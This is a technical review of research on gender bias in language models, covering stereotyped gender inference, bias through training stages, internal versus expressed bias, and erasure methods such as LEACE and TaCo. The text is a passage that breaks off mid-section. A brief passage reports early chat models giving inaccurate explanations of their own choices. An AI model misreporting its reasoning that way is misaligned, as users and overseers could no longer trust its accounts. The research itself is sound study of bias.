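Newer models still infer gender from text that doesn't state it. Ten chat models tested between May and July 2026 usually gave the stereotyped answer when asked to guess a child's gender from a phrase about a toy or a hobby. In an October 2026 study of older models, guesses shifted towards "female" for a person who only walked past a cosmetics shop. Training against stereotypes can make short answers more neutral, but in the models that researchers have examined internally, the associations remain and still affect longer texts such as stories.

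### How chat models differ from BERT

BERT fills in blanks, while a chat model predicts the next token from the words before it, adds that token to the text and repeats, so it can write a whole answer. Chat models are also much larger. GPT-3, an early model of the same type, has 175 billion parameters, compared with 355 million for the larger version of RoBERTa (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025, *Bias after Prompting*).

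Developers usually give a chat model an instruction, called a prompt, rather than fine-tuning it for each task, so its parameters don't change. They can still scrub the text in the prompt, but they have no task-specific training examples to scrub or to balance by gender, and balancing narrowed RoBERTa's gaps most.

Chat models also go through post-training, which BERT did not. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers, then train it to give some kinds of answers more often than others. One aim is to stop the model from giving stereotyped or offensive answers.

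Like the masked-pronoun tests of BERT, most tests of chat models don't involve real people, so they measure whether a model assigns a gender without good evidence, not how often it is right. Early chat models readily assigned gender without such evidence. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four and found them three to six times as likely to choose an occupation that matched the stereotype for a person's gender as one that didn't. The models also gave inaccurate explanations for their choices, which is another reason to doubt LLaMA-2's explanations of its guesses about biographies.

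### From training data to answers

Unlike most companies, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it trains its OLMo models on, so researchers can trace an association from the training text to the models' answers. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, using the first OLMo and its pretraining collection, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

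They then had three versions of the model write more than three million short texts about people in these occupations, from prompts that didn't mention gender. In the training text, the more common gender accounted for an average of 75% of the gendered words near an occupation, and it was usually male. In texts from the base model, which had only been pretrained, this share rose to 85%. With full post-training it was 75% again, but the more common gender was now female in most occupations. Men remained relatively more common in manual jobs.

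The comparison between versions is imperfect because the base model completed unfinished sentences, while the other two answered questions. Thaler and colleagues also discarded texts with no gendered words, so their figures don't measure how often each version produced such texts.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak repeated the exercise in October 2026 with a newer model, OLMo 3, at three stages of post-training (*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*). At each stage, OLMo 3 wrote stories about people in 15 occupations without being told their gender, and a second model identified the gender in each story.

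The odds that the person was a woman rose at every stage of training, to 2.31 times the base model's odds after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If the base model made half the people in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%.

The differences between occupations were far larger. Across all the stages, the odds that a secretary was female were more than a thousand times the odds that a carpenter was. Post-training therefore made women more common overall but kept the stereotyped order of the occupations. The order matters more for leakage, because a model that generates "woman" more often overall can still infer a person's gender from their job.

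It is unclear why post-training has this effect. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the first OLMo's post-training data may explain it, because they were more balanced than Dolma. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, female words are only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations are associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that these data can't account for the shift, but did not examine data from the later stages.

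Results for other models are also mixed. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), several models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. The main character was a woman in more than 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, and a man in more than 80% for only five. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), 12 models invented people, and 97% of the nurses that GPT-4 invented were women. Newer models were not consistently better at balancing men and women across occupations. GPT-5 nano did about as well as GPT-4, while GPT-5 mini did much worse.

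### From base models to prompted ones

Studies of BERT and similar models mostly found that a model's bias before fine-tuning poorly predicts its bias afterwards. Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether the same is true of prompting. They used 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun. In half, grammar alone doesn't determine whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse before she left."

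For each occupation, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male:

Selection bias = P(occupation chosen | "he") − P(occupation chosen | "she")

They measured this both from the probabilities the model gave to each possible continuation and by asking the model a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models tested, including two versions of Llama 3. The scores of pretrained models also correlated with those of their instruction-tuned versions, at 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B.

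The larger Llama 3's average bias fell from 22 points to 10 with the multiple-choice question, although the correlation was still 0.94. The bias was also concentrated in ambiguous sentences. The smaller Llama 3 averaged 49 points on those and 7 on sentences with a clear answer. Stereotypes therefore matter most where the text leaves gender open, and scrubbing produces such text.

Part of the contrast with BERT probably comes from the method of adaptation. Fine-tuning adds an output layer that can learn to ignore gender, and prompting adds no such layer. Earlier studies also compared scores from different tests, which can hide a relationship, while Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure for both steps. They report only correlations and don't claim that bias at the first step causes bias at the second.

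Instructing models to be fair did not reliably reduce bias. Asking the smaller Llama 3 to explain or reconsider its answers left its average bias at 28 to 30 points, no better than before. Having it reason with neutral placeholders before seeing the original words reduced the bias to about 6 points. However, the correlation with the original bias stayed at 0.88 or higher in the other three models.

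### Encoded and expressed bias in the same model

These studies cover only what models write. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, also measured what the models represent internally while processing the same sentences. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all chat models released in 2023 or 2024, and report mainly the Llama results.

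They began with neutral prompts such as "My friend is a nurse". Fourteen professions and six openings, such as "Someone I know", gave 84 prompts about work. Llama continued each one ten times, which produced 60 continuations per profession. A larger model then labelled each continuation female, male or neutral from explicit words such as "she" or "mother". If n_F, n_M and n_N are the numbers of each, the expressed bias for a profession is

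Bias = (n_F − n_M) ÷ (n_F + n_M + n_N)

Llama scored −0.90 for "electrician". It would get this score if it wrote, for example, 56 continuations about a man, two about a woman and two that were neutral. A score of zero can mean either that the model wrote only neutral continuations or that it wrote about men and women equally often.

To summarise all the professions, the researchers measured how far their scores were spread around the average score μ:

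Polarisation = average of |Bias − μ| ÷ (1 + |μ|)

Subtracting μ keeps a general preference for "she" or "he" from counting as a stereotype about particular jobs. Llama's polarisation was 0.44 for professions and much lower for concepts with no obvious link to gender, such as diseases and months of birth.

The next step was to find gender in the representations. The researchers gave the model contrasting pairs, such as "woman" and "man", and subtracted one representation from the other. They averaged the differences, with less weight on components that varied a lot between pairs, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a gender direction, v, for each layer. If h is the representation at the end of "My friend is a nurse", the encoded score for nurses is

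Encoded score = average of ⟨h, v⟩ over the six openings

The brackets mean multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding up the products. A positive score indicates an association with women, and a negative score indicates an association with men. "Nurse" and "librarian" had high positive scores, while "electrician" and "programmer" had negative ones. The professions were spread much further along this direction than along 200 random directions, but diseases were not.

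The encoded and expressed scores ranked the professions in much the same order, even in the early layers. In the RoBERTa experiments by Orgad and colleagues, how easily gender could be extracted was a poor guide to the model's decisions. The studies made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Orgad and colleagues compared different versions of a model that predicted occupations, while Bouchouchi and colleagues compared professions within one model and measured gender itself as the output.

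*Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) also found that encoded and expressed stereotypes were more closely correlated in the chat version of LLaMA-2 (0.55) than in BERT (0.39). However, BERT filled in blanks and LLaMA-2 wrote stories, so the different tasks may partly explain the gap.

### What fine-tuning against bias changed

Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias. Llama's score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17, and its general performance hardly changed. The encoded scores moved much less. Professions were still spread further along the gender direction than expected by chance, and their order still matched the bias the original model had expressed.

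The suppressed associations came back when the researchers prompted the fine-tuned model for descriptions based on old-fashioned gender roles, and polarisation returned to 0.39. This shows that the model had retained information about the stereotypes, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden preference, because a model could follow the same instruction using only information about what people once believed about nurses and electricians.

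To test whether the model uses the gender direction when it writes, the researchers removed that direction from every representation, at every layer and for every token:

h_new = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

The formula measures how far h points along v and subtracts that amount, leaving the information in other directions unchanged. For example, if v were (1, 0) and h were (3, 4), h_new would be (0, 4).

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Polarisation for professions |
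|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 |
| Original, gender direction removed | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, prompted for old-fashioned gender roles | 0.39 |
| The same, gender direction removed | 0.11 |

This gives stronger evidence than a probe, because changing the representation changed the output. But the researchers built the direction partly from the difference between "she" and "he", so the model may need it to choose between those words. Removing it could lower the score by making the model worse at choosing a pronoun, even if the model stores the link between nurses and women elsewhere. The result shows that gendered writing depends on this direction, but it doesn't show that removing the direction erases the stereotype.

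The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the task. Polarisation fell from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading exercises for learners of English, but it did not fall in bedtime stories about the same professions. One exercise introduced a librarian called Emily before fine-tuning, whereas afterwards the model described what librarians do and called them "they". A bedtime story about a nurse had a heroine both times, called Luna before fine-tuning and Emma afterwards.

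A likely reason is that an exercise can describe a profession in general, while a story needs a character, who usually has a name and a pronoun. The training examples came mostly from structured tests, such as multiple-choice questions, so the model had little training on stories. A developer who checked only short answers would have concluded that the fine-tuning had worked.

### Walking past a flower shop

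In all these tests, the person has the stereotyped job, so a model could be reasoning, correctly, that most nurses are women. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether a gendered word also affects the model's guess about a person's gender when the word gives almost no information about that person.

One study used 124 concepts associated with women or men, such as a cosmetics store, a hardware store, ballet and rugby, and put each into two kinds of sentence. In the direct kind, the person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a flower shop". In the indirect kind, the concept is only nearby, as in "Someone walked past a flower shop". Each had a control sentence without the concept, such as "Someone was walking down the street". Nine models then predicted the person's gender.

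With indirect sentences, such as one about walking past a shop, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as with direct sentences, such as one about shopping there.

The researchers also checked the probabilities behind the answers in the four models that had no post-training. They gave each model only the first sentence and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" (and of "female" and "male") as the next word:

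Shift = log [P(she) ÷ P(he)] with the concept − log [P(she) ÷ P(he)] in the control

The average shift towards the stereotyped gender was 0.81 for direct sentences and 0.66 for indirect ones. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds. For indirect sentences, the shift went in the stereotyped direction for 119 of the 124 concepts, so the effect doesn't depend on asking the model to guess.

Bayes' rule shows why this looks like association. After reading that someone walked past a flower shop, a careful reader should multiply the odds that the person is a woman by

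P(walks past | woman) ÷ P(walks past | man)

Women and men walk down the same streets, so this ratio is close to 1 and the guess should barely change. The ratio for people who shop there could be well above 1. A model that reasoned about the person would therefore treat the two sentences very differently.

A second experiment, unrelated to gender, supports this reading. The models completed prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's liking for koalas is no evidence of what Michael likes to eat, but in all nine models the answers were closer in meaning to "koalas" than answers to a prompt without the first sentence. In four models, the effect was stronger when the two sentences named different people than when they named the same person.

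The size of the gender effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, some of the indirect sentences do contain evidence of the person's gender, such as "Someone saw an online ad for a cosmetics store", because advertisers often target women with such ads. Second, neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop, also moved the probabilities slightly towards "she", so part of the rise from 14.2% to 34.8% may come from the wording of the sentences. This second problem cancels out in the averages over male and female concepts.

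Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, found a similar effect from other people's pronouns. They had models choose "he" or "she" for someone such as a mechanic who had finished a repair. Given only that sentence, the models' choices followed common stereotypes. After the researchers added a sentence with a pronoun for the mechanic's customer, the link to stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. In 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, simple repetition of the pronoun could not explain the effect.

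If an editor scrubs only the words about a biography's subject, the pronouns of colleagues and patients remain and could change a model's guess about the subject's gender. The word "women" in the biography of a lawyer who represents women could have the same effect. But the pronoun study also suggests that one-sentence tests can overstate how closely a model follows stereotypes in longer texts, where many other words can affect its guess.

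### Models from 2026

The nine models in the flower-shop study are fairly old. Eight are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the newest is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, although stronger models have appeared since.

Each model received 40 short phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and was asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. Each request was repeated ten times. The table shows how closely the answers matched the stereotype. A score of 100% means every answer matched, and a non-binary writer counts as half a match.

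| Model | Phrases stereotyped as feminine | Phrases stereotyped as masculine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 84.2% | 60.9% |

The scores are slightly too high because three of the 20 pairs of phrases were controls that stated the writer's gender. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 answered all the controls correctly, they matched the stereotype about 86% to 89% of the time on the rest. Gemini often attributed feminine phrases to boys but almost never attributed masculine phrases to girls, while Mistral Small 4 more often did the reverse. Bolzoni and Capraro therefore warn against treating one model's result as typical of all models.

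The phrases are far from neutral, and the prompt requires the model to give a gender. A sensible person who had to guess would also say that a child with a favourite doll is probably a girl. The test shows that current models have these associations and use them when asked for a gender, but it doesn't show that they use them without being asked.

Some chat models apply gender stereotypes without being asked. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined conversations in which users mentioned stereotyped interests but not their gender. All the models it tested made assumptions about the user's gender from such details. They sometimes did so even when the user had stated a different gender. According to the study, these assumptions can affect the content and quality of the answers.

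No published study appears to have measured how accurately the strongest models of late 2026 can guess gender from biographies with gendered words removed. The closest evidence is Gemini 3 Flash's high score on the invented Singapore résumés, which contained deliberately stereotyped clues.

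## Can gender be removed from a model's representations instead?

Gender can be removed only in part. Researchers can alter the representations of BERT-type models so that linear classifiers can no longer predict gender from them, but more complex classifiers often still can. On Bias in Bios, one such method roughly halved BERT's gaps in true positive rate (TPR) but lowered accuracy by almost six points. No method can erase gender completely and keep all the information about occupation, because the two are correlated. Rebalancing the training data narrows the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy.

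### A gender direction in word vectors

The earliest methods worked on word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers, or vector, in every context. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified the direction in which the vectors for pairs such as "he" and "she" differ. They removed that direction from the vectors for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", using the same subtraction that Bouchouchi and colleagues later applied to Llama. They also adjusted the vectors for the gendered pairs so that "nurse" was equally similar to "he" and "she".

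However, removing the gender direction hardly changes how similar "nurse" is to "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) pointed out that words with the same stereotype therefore still cluster together. A classifier can still learn which cluster a word belongs to. According to *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), Gonen and Goldberg concluded that such methods cover up the bias but leave the information deeply ingrained in the vectors.

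Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found the same pattern in three widely used sets of word vectors. They split the differences between gendered pairs into separate directions, and the main one accounted for about 48% of the variation. Removing it cut their measure of direct bias almost to zero, which is close to inevitable because the measure is a word's component along a gender direction. Bias on a second test, which compares how similar two sets of words are to lists of associated words, fell more slowly and sometimes rose as they removed more directions. Each further removal also distorted other relationships between the vectors.

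### Why debiased vectors widened the gaps

Standard debiasing can make an occupation classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues compared four kinds of input to their recurrent network on Bias in Bios. Their own variant, strong debiasing, removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she", and gives both words of each gendered pair the same vector.

| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap (points) | Accuracy of a gender probe |
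|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Original vectors, scrubbed text | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

In their explanation, the neutral words that make up about 95% of a biography add noise. In the original vectors, these words have small gender components that vary a lot from one biography to the next. The average gender component over all the words in a biography is only slightly lower for men (−0.166) than for women (−0.138), and the two distributions overlap heavily. The average over just the gendered words separates men from women cleanly. Standard debiasing sets the neutral words' components to zero but leaves "he" and "she" unchanged, so it removes the noise that had obscured the signal from the gendered words.

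This account is plausible but doesn't fully explain the numbers. The gender probe improved by only two points, while the TPR gap grew by almost a third. A recurrent network with attention can also pick out "she" without averaging it with every other word. Prost and colleagues report one figure per method and don't report the variation between training runs, so part of the increase in the gap could be due to chance.

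Strong debiasing succeeds because it is largely a form of scrubbing. It merges "he" and "she" into one vector, which is much like replacing both with a neutral pronoun. Prost and colleagues found a gap of 8.0 points when they only merged the gendered pairs, and 10.3 when they only removed the gender direction, which was worse than with the original vectors. Strong debiasing narrows the gap about as much as scrubbing and loses less accuracy, perhaps because the network can still detect that the sentence contains a pronoun.

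### Iterative nullspace projection

Concept erasure applies the same idea to representations of whole texts and learns from data which directions to remove. The method of Ravfogel and colleagues, iterative nullspace projection, begins with a linear classifier that predicts gender. This classifier multiplies each number in a representation x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score w · x. The next step removes the part of x that affects the score:

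P = I − wwᵀ ÷ (wᵀw)

x_new = Px = x − [(w · x) ÷ (w · w)]w

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero, and P moves every representation to the nearest point in that set.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers and the classifier's weights are w = (0.6, 0.8). A woman's biography at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and a man's at (−0.4, −2.2) scores −2. The projection subtracts 2w from the first and adds 2w to the second. Both land on (0.8, −0.6), where the score is zero, so the classifier can't tell them apart. They land on the same point because they differed only along w, and two biographies that also differed at right angles to w would still be distinguishable.

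In a representation with 768 numbers, many other directions also carry some information about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a new classifier on the projected representations, remove its direction too, and repeat. After removal of ten learned directions from word vectors, a linear classifier could sort words by gender with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removal of ten directions chosen by hand from pairs such as "he" and "she".

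For BERT on Bias in Bios, the researchers removed 300 directions, which left 468 of the 768 dimensions. They trained each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, to target gender leakage within occupations. They then trained a new occupation classifier on the remaining representations. They did not fine-tune BERT, and they left names and pronouns in the text.

| Representation | Occupation accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap (points) | Correlation between gap and share of women |
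|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 | 0.89 → 0.67 |
| Summed word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 | 0.90 → 0.43 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | 0.88 → 0.47 |

Erasure lowered the correlation to 0.43 when word vectors were summed. Scrubbing left it at 0.71 in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, which averaged the vectors. But erasure also lowered BERT's accuracy by 5.7 points. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with gender, since the method removes 300 directions, or 39% of the representation. Removing 300 random directions instead would show how much of the loss is unrelated to gender.

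In word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the most male-leaning words from the most female-leaning ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after removal, no better than chance. A small neural network still reached 85.0%. The main results for BERT don't include how well a probe could still predict gender.

The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg described also disappeared almost entirely, but the words around each profession changed much less. Before erasure, a profession's gender lean had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of its 100 nearest neighbours that originally leaned the same way, and erasure lowered this only to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the remaining correlation isn't always bias, because "chemist" belongs near other scientific words even if those words once leaned male.

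Removing so many directions may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of nullspace projection with a single projection along the line between the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed other relationships between words less.

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, turns the single projection into an exact solution. As He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe it, the method makes the average representation of women equal to that of men, and changes the representations as little as possible in doing so:

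x_new = x − Σ^½ P Σ^(−½) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the representation vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−½) rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. P then keeps only the part that lies along the direction in which the averages for women and men differ, and Σ^½ restores the original scale before the subtraction.

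When the averages are equal, a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't use the representations to predict gender. On the data used to fit LEACE, logistic regression can do no better than give everyone the same probability of being a woman. The guarantee covers any linear predictor and any convex loss, a broad family of error measures that includes the one used in logistic regression.

It doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose that, in one dimension, half the women are at −1 and half at +1, while all the men are at 0. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But a classifier that uses the distance from zero identifies everyone's gender correctly. Even a hand-picked cut-off of 0.5 would be right for 75% of people if the groups were equal in size, because accuracy is not a convex measure.

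The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the method. On new biographies the averages may differ slightly, and a probe may do better than chance. Because LEACE equalises averages over the whole population, female and male surgeons can still have different averages.

A variant in *LEACE* (2023) makes an even smaller change, but requires knowing the gender of each person whose text the system processes. If z is 1 for women and 0 for men, and p is the share of women, its formula reduces to

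x_new = x − (average for women − average for men)(z − p)

This shifts each group to the common average. An employer that had deleted gender from its applications couldn't use it.

### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

One way to go further is to erase what a neural network can read. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural probe for gender and uses its gradient, ∇f, which gives the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest at a particular point. If f(x) is the score, expressed as log odds, one step is

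x_new = x − f(x)∇f(x) ÷ ‖∇f(x)‖²

For a linear probe, the gradient is the same everywhere and the step is an ordinary nullspace projection. The gradient of a neural probe varies from text to text, so each representation moves in its own direction towards the probe's decision boundary. The method then repeats this step with new probes. Unlike nullspace projection, it doesn't remove a dimension each time.

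TaCo, the method of Jourdan and colleagues, deletes whole components instead. They start from a model fine-tuned to predict occupation and collect its final representations of all the biographies in a table, A, with one row per person. They approximate this table as the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ UW

Each of the 20 columns of U is a component, and W records how they combine to rebuild the original representation. The researchers tried three standard ways to find the components, including principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD).

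They then train a neural network to predict gender from the representations and another to predict occupation. To rank the components, they multiply each one by random numbers between 0 and 1 and record how much the predictions change. The importance of component i is the share of the variation that would remain, on average, if all the other components stayed fixed:

Importance of i = E[Var(prediction | all components except i)] ÷ Var(prediction)

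One method is to delete the components with the highest ratio of importance for gender to importance for occupation, then train a new occupation classifier on the rest. In RoBERTa, the component that contained pronouns was over six times as important for gender as for occupation, so it would be deleted early. Another component, which reflected the biographies of professors, had an importance of 33% for occupation and 12% for gender, so it would be kept longer.

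Jourdan and colleagues tested TaCo on RoBERTa, DistilBERT and two other models. LEACE and a related linear method hid gender well from logistic regression, but a two-layer neural network could still recover it. TaCo with PCA or SVD reduced that network's accuracy at predicting gender much more, with a small loss in occupation accuracy. It also gave a better trade-off than scrubbing. PCA worked slightly better, but its components were hard to interpret.

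### Does TaCo destroy the information?

Jourdan and colleagues argue that no model can recover the gender information TaCo removes, because TaCo destroys it, whereas earlier methods only hide it from linear classifiers. This is true of information that exists only in the components TaCo deletes, but it is equally true of the directions that nullspace projection and LEACE remove. Those methods fail against neural networks because the rest of the representation still contains gender information. TaCo also keeps part of the representation, which may contain gender information too.

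Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a component can contain information about both gender and occupation, as the importance scores show. The professor component accounts for 12% of the variation in RoBERTa's gender predictions. In DistilBERT, one component has an importance of 37% for occupation and 17% for gender. Keeping such components leaves gender information in place, but deleting them would damage the occupation classifier.

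The two-layer network in their test gives only a minimum for how much gender information remains, because a stronger probe might find more. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a representation seemed protected against the classifier used in training, but new classifiers of the same design could often extract the attribute. TaCo also compresses RoBERTa's 768 dimensions to 20 before it deletes any components. The plots start with one deleted component, so they don't show how much gender information the compression alone removes.

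The results therefore support only the weaker claim that TaCo leaves less gender information for a small neural network to find than linear erasure does. They don't show whether the resulting decisions are fairer, because Jourdan and colleagues measured gender prediction and occupation accuracy, not TPR gaps. Orgad and colleagues found in experiments on balanced data that how easily a probe could extract gender was a poor guide to those gaps. Erasure also changes only the representation, so anyone who has the text can still use another model to predict gender. RoBERTa did this with 90% accuracy even from scrubbed biographies.

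### Why erasing gender also erases occupation

In Bias in Bios, occupation alone predicts a person's gender correctly about 62% of the time. Any method that pushes the accuracy of gender prediction below that level must therefore make some occupations harder to recognise.

He and colleagues prove a stronger result for tasks with two categories. Consider an invented sample of 100 nurses, 91 of them women, and 100 surgeons, 15 of them women. A perfect occupation score is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. Its average is 0.86 for women and 0.10 for men, so it reveals gender even though it describes only jobs. LEACE has to make these averages equal. If the representation contained only this score, LEACE would have to delete it, and with it all the information about occupation.

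If the representation also records gender separately, LEACE can use that record to cancel the difference by subtracting 0.76 from every woman's score.

| Person | Occupation score before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.24 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 0 | −0.76 |
| Male surgeon | 0 | 0 |

The averages for women and men are now both 0.10, but the score separates women from men within each occupation, which it did not do before. Female nurses and male surgeons, who make up 88% of the sample, are also much closer together, with a gap of 0.24 instead of 1. A cut-off of 0.12 would still separate them, but real representations are noisy, and noise causes more errors when the gap is smaller.

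A non-linear method can't avoid this conflict. Suppose that a representation e reveals nothing about gender to someone who already knows the occupation. Then

P(e | woman) − P(e | man) = [P(nurse | woman) − P(nurse | man)] × [P(e | nurse) − P(e | surgeon)]

Complete erasure of gender makes the left side zero. The first bracket isn't zero, because women in the sample are more likely than men to be nurses. The second bracket must then be zero for every e, so the representation contains no information about occupation. A useful representation can therefore hide gender overall or within occupations, but not both.

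With 28 occupations the conflict is less severe, because the right side becomes a sum over all of them, and its terms can cancel even if the occupations don't all look the same. For example, a representation could still distinguish occupations that are equally common among women and men.

He and colleagues tested their theory on images. In one experiment, the task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

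Their alternative equalises the average representations of each gender within each category of the task, instead of across the whole population. It recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and leaked about as much gender information within diagnoses as LEACE did. It still doesn't protect against non-linear classifiers.

For an occupation classifier, it is better to erase gender within each occupation than across all occupations together. A TPR gap compares women and men in the same job, so it disappears if their representations follow the same distribution. The representations can still reveal that a nurse is probably a woman, because the classifier has to recognise nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had already moved in this direction by training each of their gender classifiers on a single occupation.

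### Changing the training instead

Developers can also discourage a classifier from using gender while it learns. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, do this without gender labels. Word vectors for people's names carry information about gender and race, so the researchers penalise a classifier if its confidence in the correct occupation varies with those vectors:

Total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

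For each occupation, one version of the penalty measures the covariance between a person's name vector, n, and the probability, p, that the classifier gives to their true occupation:

Covariance = E[(p − average p)(n − average n)]

The penalty is the length of this vector, averaged over occupations, and λ sets its strength. Another version sorts the names into 12 clusters and penalises differences in average confidence between the clusters. The finished classifier doesn't need anyone's name. Developers can use the method where they have no gender labels or can't legally use them, and it can also help people whose names don't reveal their gender, such as a woman called Alex.

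The penalty had only a small effect on Bias in Bios. Its best setting lowered the root mean square TPR gap from 17.3 to 16.5 points, while scrubbing alone lowered it to 11.1 and scrubbing with the penalty lowered it to 10.7. Romanov and colleagues attribute the small effect to overfitting, since their classifier had a weight for each of more than 11,000 words. With a stronger penalty on scrubbed text, the gap was 5 points on the training biographies and 11.2 on new ones.

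The penalty worked much better on a dataset about income, where it cut the gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points. But that dataset lists each person's sex and race, and the researchers invented names to match, so the names were unusually good proxies for both.

Chen and colleagues had more success on Bias in Bios by changing the training data. The next table compares their combination of reweighting and swapped copies with the other methods. The starting points differ, so only the change within each row is informative.

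| Method | Model | Accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap (points) | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | BERT, not fine-tuned | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | 48% |
| Reweighting and swapped copies | BERT, fine-tuned | 95.6% → 95.8% | 7.5 → 4.6 | 38% |
| Scrubbing | One-layer network | 78.8% → 78.5% | 17.3 → 11.1 | 36% |
| Name penalty | One-layer network | 78.8% → 78.1% | 17.3 → 16.5 | 5% |

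(For the one-layer network, accuracy is the TPR averaged over occupations.) Chen and colleagues' accuracy is so high partly because they kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out only the job title. This gave their classifier more information, which may also explain why its gaps were small from the start.

Swapping gendered words only in pretraining did not narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues tested Zari, a version of the BERT-type model ALBERT pretrained on swapped text. After ordinary fine-tuning, Zari's gap was 8.4 points, compared with 7.9 for standard ALBERT.

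They also trained BERT to detect toxic comments, and there the two kinds of fairness conflicted. The original classifier labelled comments about women as toxic 2.8 percentage points less often than comments about men. Reweighting narrowed this difference to 1.4 points but increased the effect of swapping the gendered words from 0.9 to 1.4 points. In the training data, 10.0% of the comments about women and 12.1% of those about men were toxic, so a perfect classifier would show a difference of about 2.1 points, not zero. Repeating examples to balance the groups and adding copies with the gendered words swapped gave a difference of 2.1 points and reduced the effect of swapping to 0.2 points.

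### Keeping the gender that a text states

Some tasks require information about gender. In "The doctor examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring", the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, and a model continuing the story should keep calling her "she". Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, try to remove the stereotype attached to "doctor" but preserve this factual information.

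They measure a stereotype much as Bartl and colleagues did, by how much revealing an occupation changes a model's preference for "he" over "she". The scale is logarithmic, and zero means no change.

They then train a probe that rotates the model's representations so that a small number of dimensions hold each kind of information. Stereotypes occupied between 18 and 80 dimensions, depending on the model, and some of these also held factual gender. One filter deletes all the stereotype dimensions, while a gentler one keeps those that matter more for factual gender than for stereotypes.

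The researchers tested both filters on paragraphs about named people, in which the model had to fill in a hidden pronoun. The table also gives the average squared stereotype score for 104 neutral nouns, mostly occupations. For the larger BERT they filtered the top four layers, and for the other two models only the top layer. (ELECTRA is another BERT-type model.)

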